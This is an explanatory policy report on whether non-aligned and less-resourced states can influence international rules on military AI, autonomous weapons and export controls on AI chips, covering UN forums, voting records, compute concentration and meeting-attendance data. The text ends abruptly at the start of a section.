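# Can non-aligned and less-resourced states shape the rules for military AI and for AI relevant to weapons of mass destruction?

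## Who makes the rules for military AI, and what would it mean to shape them?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets. No treaty deals with it by name. The general law of armed conflict still applies, so anyone who attacks, with or without software, must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether this law is enough. The debate takes place in several forums, including the UN General Assembly in New York, meetings of a weapons treaty's members in Geneva, and summits outside the UN.

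Most of the governments negotiating these rules do not build the technology. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about the most capable AI (what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, when to release it). Chesterman also cites a 2024 count by a UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was principal researcher. It found that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich industrial democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on governments, arguing that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out agreements even where companies and campaigners take part.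 Both can be right, because a government can have a full vote on the rules for a technology it has no part in making. How much that vote matters depends on the technology and the forum.

### What there is to regulate

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A crew might, for example, launch a drone over a stretch of front to dive on whatever matches a stored profile of an armoured vehicle. The crew may not know which vehicle it will hit, or when. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners prefer "killer robots". As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, a drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

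Much military AI does not fire weapons. In targeting support, for example, a program sifts surveillance footage and proposes targets to an officer, who then decides. This is clearly distinct from an autonomous weapon on paper, but less so in use, because an officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds has little more than a formal say. Governments that sent their views to the UN secretary-general in 2025 raised this worry about shrinking decision time, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

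Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. States could use AI in these systems to analyze early-warning data and assess whether missiles are on their way. Only the nine states that have nuclear weapons can directly change how these systems work.

Civilian AI could also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, even with no army involved. For example, a model that a company sells to biologists might also give a poisoner usable advice on producing a toxin. Such a model fits badly into the UN's division of labour because it belongs on both sides of what Bruun and colleagues describe as a clear separation between military and civilian AI. The UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have mandates for non-military uses only.

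Each set of rules would therefore have to change the behaviour of a different party, whether an army, a nuclear-armed government or a software company. Gaining influence over the rules for autonomous weapons may not give a state any influence over the others.

### Non-aligned and less-resourced states

The Non-Aligned Movement dates from 1961, when governments that wanted to join neither the American nor the Soviet camp held their first summit in Belgrade. Members were not to belong to military alliances that great powers had formed against each other. NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists 121 members, most of them developing countries. The Movement has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country that chairs it coordinates its work. IISD's *Non-Aligned Movement Reaffirms Multilateralism,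 Inclusive Trading System* lists Uganda as chair from 2024 to 2027.

Uganda therefore speaks for the Movement in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda*, delivered in October 2025, sets out common positions on AI. Members that belong to the Geneva weapons treaty see an urgent need for a treaty or protocol on autonomous weapons that legally binds the states that join it. The Movement wants military AI discussed inside the UN, with all states participating as equals, and has "grave concerns" about any AI in nuclear command. It also insists that no rule should hinder developing countries' access to AI for peaceful purposes, which may conflict with strict controls on dangerous civilian models.

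The Non-Aligned Movement's 121 members do not always vote together. The Movement makes its own decisions by consensus, which NTI describes as substantial agreement short of unanimity. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* shows how members split in 2023, when the committee first voted on the subject. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, all members, joined Russia as the only states voting against, while Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates, also members, abstained. India and Pakistan, both non-aligned and nuclear-armed, routinely oppose each other on arms control. Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* reported that in November 2026, 180 states voted for a resolution on regional arms control sponsored by Pakistan and Belarus, and only India and Israel voted against it.

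Less-resourced states are those with few diplomats, technical experts or computing resources to devote to AI diplomacy, whatever their alignment. Many belong to the Movement, but some do not, and some members are well resourced. India, a member, has nuclear weapons, a large diplomatic service and a big software industry. Singapore and Saudi Arabia are also members, and both are rich. Tonga and Kiribati are outside the Movement and have tiny foreign services, yet both co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. New Zealand, also outside the Movement, is small, rich and an ally of Australia. It was one of seven states that proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons before the November 2026 conference in Geneva.

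The distinction matters because "small states" often get credit for diplomatic successes led by Austria, Ireland or New Zealand, which have well-staffed missions. Their success does not mean that Sierra Leone or Tonga could have done the same.

### Where governments decide

The forums differ in who may enter, how many objections it takes to stop a text, and what legal force the result has.

| Forum | Who sits | How it decides | Does the output bind? |
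|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or adoption without a vote | No; resolutions recommend |
| Weapons Convention (CCW) and its Expert group | 128 parties; other states may observe | Consensus | A protocol binds the states that accept it; reports and mandates do not create weapons law |
| Military AI summits | Governments that the hosts invite, with companies and researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse the final text | No |
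| Treaty bodies for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Parties to each treaty | Consensus in practice; parties to the chemical treaty can vote if it fails | The treaties bind their parties; review documents are mostly political |
| Supplier groups | Exporting states that existing members admit | Consensus | Not in international law; members apply the guidelines through national export controls |
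| Bilateral talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Only if they conclude a treaty |

The Weapons Convention is the Geneva treaty formally called the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Expert group on autonomous weapons is made up of government delegations, despite its name. In supplier groups, exporters coordinate which sensitive goods they will sell and to whom.

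In the bottom rows of the table, most states have no seat. In October 2025, for example, the Movement could only call for Russia and the United States to renew the commitments in New START, their treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired the following February.

Unlike consensus forums, the General Assembly decides by vote, with one vote for each member and no vetoes. Most texts need a majority of those present and voting, but recommendations on maintaining international peace and security are among the "important questions" that need two thirds, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)*. The resulting resolutions have little legal weight. United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* describes them as recommendations and adds that only the Security Council's resolutions have the potential to bind. The Council has 15 members, five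 of them permanent and with a veto. It has held formal debates on AI since 2023, but the latest, in September 2025, was not intended to reach a decision. The Non-Aligned Movement is also wary of law made by the Council and objects to what it sees as the Council's habit of legislating for everyone else.

The UN General Assembly can still order a report or call a meeting. Its 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended.

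Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects, but states don't have to like it. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day of the Expert group's work in September 2026, Türkiye was "ready to join consensus" on the final report, provided that others understood part of it in a particular way. The group adopted the report that day, so on paper Türkiye agreed to the same thing as the report's keenest supporters. One objection is also enough to block a text. For this reason, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any deal in this forum is likely to have a low common denominator.

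Consensus formally gives every state the same power to block a text, Sierra Leone as much as Russia. That power is most useful to states that are content with things as they are. A state that wants a new rule gets only some leverage from it over weak or unwelcome drafts. Consensus therefore tends to favour the states that already have the weapons, though it also protects small states from rules that others would impose on them.

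The contrast between consensus and voting is clearest on nuclear disarmament. The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, although the Movement had warned that another failure was "not an option". In October the First Committee voted on a disarmament resolution. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that it passed by 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. The resolution refers to the May failure and urges nuclear-armed states to meet their disarmament obligations. It was the 33rd year running that the Assembly had backed such a resolution.

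A document's legal force depends on its type, and strong verbs can mislead. In its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly "calls upon" parties to the Weapons Convention to finish their draft elements of an instrument. In another text from the same day, on AI in nuclear command, it "demanded" human control. Neither verb creates a legal duty. A political declaration, such as the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023, is a promise that governments endorse one by one. A government that breaks it may damage its reputation but does not break the law. A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join. If the main military powers stay out, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not legally restrict their weapons, though it might still put pressure on them in other ways.

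### What influence would look like

Natorski's three tasks for states (agenda-setting, negotiation and implementation) nearly work as a measure of influence, but negotiation should be split in two, because a delegation can get a paragraph into the text and still fail to get the mandate it wants. This gives four stages of influence: getting a matter on the agenda, changing the text, affecting the decision, and changing what states do.

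The evidence for who sets the agenda is who tabled the resolutions. Austria led all three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025, and the Netherlands and South Korea led the two on military AI. None of these three states belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. Many co-sponsors are members, but co-sponsoring a text is much less work than writing it and finding the votes. In 2025 the Movement presented seven resolutions to the First Committee, on subjects from environmental norms to the Indian Ocean, and none was about AI. Individual members may still act where the Movement does not.

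At the text stage, influence can be judged by comparing early proposals with the final draft to see whose wording survived. In 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the Expert group's description of autonomous weapons. Most states wanted it removed because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property. The group then explored a compromise, based on an idea from the International Committee of the Red Cross, that would keep the word but add a sentence making clear that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. The majority thus got much of what it wanted, but a count of states' own proposals would have missed this because the idea came from the Red Cross committee.

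A decision has shifted when a vote or a mandate comes out differently from what the powerful states wanted at the start, but the cause of a shift is hard to establish. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one, and Israel went from abstaining to opposing. Bruun and colleagues attribute these changes to, among other things, the change of administration in Washington and rising geopolitical tension. Nobody in the First Committee had persuaded the United States to drop its support. A shift toward a coalition's position needs the same scrutiny before the coalition takes credit for it.

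Conduct is the most important stage and the hardest to observe. Good evidence would be a military withdrawing a system or rewriting its orders on who approves a strike, or a company withholding a model's dangerous abilities, with some sign that the new rule was the reason. For autonomous weapons, public information does not always establish even how much a human was involved in a given attack.

Speeches and vote totals are weak evidence of influence, though they are much easier to collect and diplomats cite them constantly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports that 156 delegations spoke in the general debate of the committee's 2025 session and that delegates made 471 interventions in the thematic discussions, up from 435 the year before. These figures show that states spoke, but not whether anyone changed a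 draft in response.

Votes are a little more informative, because they put a government's position on record. But a vote for a recommendation commits a government to little, and the total doesn't show which states are in the minority. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 163 states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026 and five voted against. The five were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Support was also broad inside the Weapons Convention, where by August Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaigners' coalition, had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, just over half of the membership. In November the convention's parties, who decide by consensus, agreed to two more years of work on an instrument but not to negotiate a binding one. The 158-vote majority would begin to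 suggest influence over the decision if it led one of the five to change its position, or if the 163 states took the subject to a forum where five objections could not stop them.

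## Why should states without advanced AI have a say?

Tonga and the United States each have one vote in the General Assembly, but the United States has most of the world's computing power for making advanced AI and Tonga has next to none. Governments that want all states to take part in negotiations tend to start from their equal votes, while those that prefer a smaller group start from the gap in computing power.

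### Where the chips, computing and models are

The most capable models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips, according to *Research and Development*, part of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

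Computing capacity is a better measure than the number of data centres, which differ enormously in size. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips went. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The rest of the world has less than a fifth. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the leading models, rent almost all of their computing from larger firms.

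China is second to the United States in both AI hardware and models, but it is much closer in models. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to the United Nations University, Chinese developers released 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from American developers. The rest of the world is far behind on both measures. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

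Some other countries do have a place in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the chain into 137 positions and looked at who occupies them in 47 countries and territories. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, but Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government might use such a position as leverage, but Liu and Turobov caution that the location of a company's head office or factory does not prove that the government controls the activity.

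Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap between countries in their ability to use advanced AI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months. A ministry in Nairobi can therefore run a model nearly as good as any it could rent from a company in California, if it has the chips, the electricity and the staff. Many countries lack more basic infrastructure. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a figure of 27% for the share of people in low-income countries who have internet access. Armed groups can also download open-weight models, and downloading one gives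 a government no say in what the next will be able to do or whether its developer will publish it.

### How American export rules sort countries

Because the chips are mostly American designs, Washington can decide who gets them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and some Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the export-control office of the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly the equivalent of 760 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). If a data centre's operator will not answer questions about its customers, officials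 may treat it as a potential violator. Existing providers have ninety days to get licences.

The rule also now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government suspects that chips are being diverted from there to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Officials will decide applications case by case, and the rule lists no factors for them to weigh.

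The chip trade now has a rough ranking of countries. At the bottom are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries in Group D:5. The new limits on rented computing target companies from these countries, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Above them are the five countries that need a licence for every shipment. Elsewhere, the new restrictions depend on who a data centre's customers are. American companies can build in any of the five on easier terms than local companies can. This matters most in Malaysia, where the state of Johor has 16 of the country's 27 new data centres.

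Four of the five countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (Brazil does not), and none of them had a vote on the rule. ChinaTalk reports that the US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. It doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, since President Trump has taken Nvidia's side in a separate scandal over diverted chips. That uncertainty is also a burden, because a company in Johor has to plan around a policy that may change with politics in Washington.

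### Terms that companies set

Companies also write their own rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of people inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

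The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons, which are also the subject of the Geneva talks, but foreign governments had no standing in it. Anthropic's surveillance condition protected only people in the United States. The Pentagon's reaction supports Chesterman's point that states keep formidable powers over firms, though in practice it is mainly the state where a firm is based that has them.

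A proposal from November 2026 would go further. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each laboratory passing a limit only after it shows adequate safeguards. They proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An agreement among the laboratories could affect every country's access to advanced AI and exposure to its risks more than most UN resolutions do, but so far the debate is between two companies in San Francisco.

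### Four arguments for a say

Having a say can mean being consulted before others decide, having a vote, or having a veto. Campaigners for inclusion often ask for "meaningful participation", which could mean any of these, and the arguments for it do not all support the same one.

One argument is that people who may be killed by a weapon have a claim to be heard on the rules for its use. Many of them live in countries that do not make the weapon, so those countries should have a say. In *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, a paper for a commission that the Dutch government set up, Soliman (2025) points to the Horn of Africa and the Sahel, where drone warfare has spread, often with help from outside powers.

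The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a more recent case. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

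The argument from exposure holds whichever account is right. If an army can strike a thousand targets in a day, people living near those targets have a stake in how carefully officers check each one, even if the error at Minab turns out to have been entirely human.

The positions of exposed states are less predictable. Ukraine has been under attack since 2022 and uses autonomous weapons itself, which Chesterman notes many governments have quietly tolerated out of sympathy. Iran abstained in December 2025 when the General Assembly voted to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, according to the United Nations' record of the vote. Exposure is therefore a reason to ask these governments for their views, but they may not want stricter rules. It can also justify giving them a vote on general rules of warfare, because armed states could simply ignore their views if they had no vote.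 It cannot justify a veto, because nearly every state is exposed to someone's weapons, and Russia, Israel and the United States could all claim a veto on the same ground.

A more practical argument is that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to make. Military AI is spreading far beyond the countries that lead in it, so rules that only a few states accept will fail in many of the places where people use the weapons. Türkiye is Soliman's best example. By the end of 2024, the Turkish company Baykar had signed export agreements with 35 countries for its TB2 drone, and it accounted for $1.8 billion of Türkiye's $7.1 billion in defence exports that year. (Soliman calls the TB2 autonomous, but a crew on the ground flies it and fires its weapons.) If Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict sales of armed drones and Türkiye did not, buyers would go to Türkiye.

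But governments and companies also follow rules they had no part in making. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union standards on data protection, and more recently on AI, spread to countries that had no vote on them. Critics they cite say the borrowed rules fit local conditions and enforcement capacity badly, which slightly supports the argument for inclusion. Still, the size of a market can lead others to comply with rules they didn't help write. Chesterman also offers no evidence that states outside the main AI governance initiatives have behaved worse than those inside them.

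The argument is strong where many states must cooperate and weak where few must. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly need the United States and China, plus the countries that host their data centres. A limit on cheap attack drones would need dozens of producers and buyers. Any state whose cooperation a rule requires already has something like a veto, because it can refuse to join. This gives Türkiye a good deal of weight on drones and Tonga hardly any, so an argument that campaigners use for equality in fact ranks states by how much trouble they could cause. (Whether adding states makes agreement harder is a separate question.)

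The third argument is that leaving out states without advanced AI makes the rules worse, because rules work better when the people writing them know how a technology causes harm. States that have lived with proxy wars and arms flowing to militias know things about this that the leading states may not. Soliman gives the example of Sudan, where factions in the civil war have used deepfakes (fabricated video or audio that passes as real), and cites a 2021 finding that more than 80% of African countries lacked a comprehensive cybersecurity strategy. Someone drafting rules in Geneva with well-guarded arsenals in mind could easily overlook the risk that a drone is captured, a model is copied, or an attack hits a country with no office to report it to.

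It is hard to show that leading states miss these risks. American officials also worry about weapons reaching armed groups, and they have large intelligence services to track it. Soliman asserts that the blind spot exists but doesn't identify a rule that went wrong because of it. There is better evidence that governments rank risks differently. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy groups the main dangers under four headings, which Okolo and Raji list as environmental harm, failures in the systems themselves (such as bias), structural effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The strategy gives pollution more prominence than the EU's AI law does, because mining and oil companies have long left waste behind in African countries. None of the four headings is about weapons, so the strategy only indirectly supports giving these states a role in military rules.

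If these states' contribution is knowledge, an expert from Khartoum or a regional organisation could supply it through consultation, without any government having a vote. It also matters that these states receive information. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI over American objections, as AP (2026) reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. But the panel's mandate is civilian, so it won't advise on targeting software.

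The last argument is about consent, and export controls are its clearest case. A state should not have to bear a heavy burden from a rule it had no chance to influence. Controls on chips, and perhaps one day on models, place such burdens on countries that neither wrote the controls nor are their target, so those countries should have a say in them. Okolo and Raji extend the point to technology in general. They argue that countries in what they call the Global Majority (most of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania) depend on systems that others designed for other conditions, and that the leading countries' wealth and their power over the rules reinforce each other.

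The usual reply is that nobody has a right to buy American chips. A government that may refuse to sell a missile may also refuse to sell a processor, and the buyer has no say in the decision. Washington also has reason to look at Malaysia in particular. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, since it could partly reflect differences in how the two customs services record goods. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

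This reply works for a plain refusal to sell. It works less well for the November rule, which makes the sale conditional on which customers a Malaysian data centre serves. The rule is also more lenient toward an American-owned data centre in Johor than toward a Malaysian-owned one in the same town. The United States is in effect regulating business on another state's territory. That state can reasonably ask to be consulted, through notice, published criteria and a way to contest a refusal. If several exporting countries set the controls together, it could also ask for a vote in the group. But its lack of consent cannot justify a veto, which would let a buyer compel a seller to sell even where the goods might end up with a third country's army.

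### Capability and representation

Many officials in leading states would reject the premise behind this. They hold that responsibility should follow capability, because only a state that has a system can test, change or withdraw it. That state also bears the consequences of restraint, which could include its soldiers' deaths if a rival cheats. States that own no such system can vote for the strictest text available without giving anything up, and when the owners ignore it, everyone learns that such texts can be ignored. CNews, a Russian technology outlet, reports in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* that the American representative at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 opposed global governance of AI and objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone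 else in AI and meant to stay there.

The objection is right about technical detail. A state that has never run a missile-warning network can contribute little on how to test software for one. The objection is also a good reason to refuse vetoes to states that would bear none of a rule's burden. But a state's ability to do harm is normally a reason for others to watch it, and only sometimes a reason to let it write the rules. Factory owners know the most about their own chimneys, but their neighbours still get a say about the smoke. If capability alone decided who made the rules, Anthropic and OpenAI would also have a better claim than nearly every government, including most American allies. Few of the officials who raise the objection would accept that, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

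Another doubt is whether governments speak for their people. The arguments from exposure and consent are about people, but governments hold the seats, and many were not freely elected. A delegate in New York can hardly speak for people on both sides of Sudan's civil war, and may represent one of the forces they fear. A government may also want surveillance tools and drones that its citizens would ban. If the rules need the consent of the people they affect, agreement from such a government's delegate does not provide it.

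This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a large majority in the General Assembly as the voice of most of humanity. But it is not a reason to prefer small-group agreements, because China and Russia would sit in most of the small groups that matter, and American voters have never voted on Maven. It is a reason to hear from people besides diplomats, including civilians who have lived under drones, medical workers and the Red Cross. They can be consulted without settling whether their governments are legitimate. Letting a bad government vote on their behalf is harder to defend. The one modest justification is that it may still protect its country from some harms that no other delegation would raise.

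### Equity language and great-power rivalry

The language of equality is also useful to powerful states. A government that wants to embarrass its rivals can sponsor a text about fairness for developing countries and win those countries' votes without giving anything up. A Russian resolution in November 2026 shows how this can work and what its limits are.

Russia took up a demand that came from other states. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for these countries' "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.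 When the Assembly appointed the panel, China asked it to make help for poorer countries a core issue and Iran said that developing countries must be heard, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Ukraine abstained, objecting to the Russian expert's links to institutions in Moscow.

Russia then brought a 13-point draft on supporting the two bodies to the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reported that the draft warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI, called for wider access for developing countries, and expressly excluded military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* adds that it called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI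 system.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The EconoTimes article also gives 47 for a trade resolution at the same meeting, so one of its two figures may be a mistake, but the difference in abstentions doesn't change the result. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, while the Russian mission, in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), dates it to the 24th. The Russian date is probably right, because it was still the evening of the 24th in New York when the first reports appeared. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

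Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The opponents mostly avoided arguing against equality. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), that the supporters did not want a handful of states and corporations dictating their digital future. The headline suggests how Moscow wanted people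 to read the vote.

Russia's record on weapons makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that its motives are tactical. In December 2025, Russia and North Korea voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange the informal exchanges in Geneva. Belarus and Nicaragua abstained. Four of the five sponsors of the 2026 draft had declined to support talks on military AI in a forum open to every state. Russia's representative at the UN has also said there is no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru. Russia was asking for everyone to have a say over civilian AI, where American companies lead, while resisting the same demand over weapons that its own army uses.

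The states that voted with Russia may have had their own reasons. Mexico voted yes while insisting that the panel and the dialogue keep the mandates the Assembly had given them. India has its own AI industry to promote. At least 42 of the Non-Aligned Movement's 121 members did not vote for the text, though it was written to appeal to them. The 2025 resolution on military AI, which Russia opposed, got 167 votes. By Vedomosti's count, 140 states backed China's 2024 resolution on AI cooperation, which was also about access for developing countries. Governments that want a larger role for poorer states evidently consider who is proposing a text and what it would do.

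One reason to give states without advanced AI a vote is that they can then refuse to endorse someone else's campaign, whereas either side can quote a state that is only consulted. Zambia, for example, abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the next global dialogue.

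## What keeps less-resourced states from taking part on equal terms?

Zambia's complaint about money also applies to weapons talks, because a government may have a seat and a vote but nobody to send. The shortage shows even when states only have to reply in writing. In 2024 the UN secretary-general asked states for their views on autonomous weapons, and the replies covered 73 states. When he asked about other military uses of AI the following year, 31 states replied, according to Bruun and colleagues. They think the difference suggests that states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons.

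The drop is smaller when counted in submissions, from 58 to 31. Human Rights Watch (2024), which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 58 submissions from the 73 states in 2024, so at least 15 of those states had joined another's submission. Many governments could also adapt what they had already said in ten years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Still, five in six UN members sent nothing on military AI in 2025. They cannot all have been poor, so some must have lacked interest.

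The UN advisory body whose count Chesterman cites found in 2024 that 118 states were party to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives. All seven were outside the UN, and a poor country cannot simply sign up to a G7 statement, so this often-cited figure reflects a lack of invitations more than a lack of capacity. Invitations have since become more common, though states still need people, time and money to use them. Every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly also opened the military AI exchanges it scheduled for June 2026 to all states.

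### Who turns up

*Patterns of Participation in Multilateral Disarmament Forums* (Hugo and Egeland, 2020) provides the most detailed attendance figures, cataloguing 13,696 people from the official participant lists of 24 meetings between 2015 and 2018. The meetings dealt with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They included four sessions of the First Committee but no meetings of the Weapons Convention. On average, states with economies above $500 billion registered for 21.3 of the 24 meetings, while states with economies below $5 billion registered for 6.5, with delegations less than a third of the size. Russia registered almost 25 people per meeting and the United States about 17.

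These numbers are imperfect because people listed as participants may not have attended, and the averages count a state as absent from meetings of treaties it never joined. But when Hugo and Egeland counted only each treaty's own parties, the largest economies still attended most often in nearly every forum. The size of a state's economy was a better guide to participation than its wealth per head. Iceland, which is rich but tiny, sent fewer than two people on average.

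Location seems to matter a lot. On average, only 5% of the smallest economies registered for meetings of the landmine treaty, against 74% for the First Committee in New York. Five of the six best-attended meetings were in New York. All UN members have a mission there, as Bruun and colleagues note, but not all have one in Geneva, where the Weapons Convention meets. Politics matters too. In 2017, 60% of the smallest economies registered for the New York negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but only 8 of the 23 largest did, although the other 15 could have afforded to go.

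*Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* (Minor, 2016) examined 13 forums between 2010 and 2014 and found that lower-income countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold formal roles such as chair.

Attendance figures for the expert group itself are less complete. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that 88 states attended in August 2018. The United Nations' *List of participants* for the group's 2019 sessions names at least seven people for Algeria, including officials from the ministries of defence and higher education and from the national police. Algeria is non-aligned, but it was not short of people that year. A shortage of people matters for the states with only one name on the list or none.

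### From the first draft to the last night

A mission in Geneva might have only two diplomats to cover the Expert group's work in 2026, along with trade, health and human rights.

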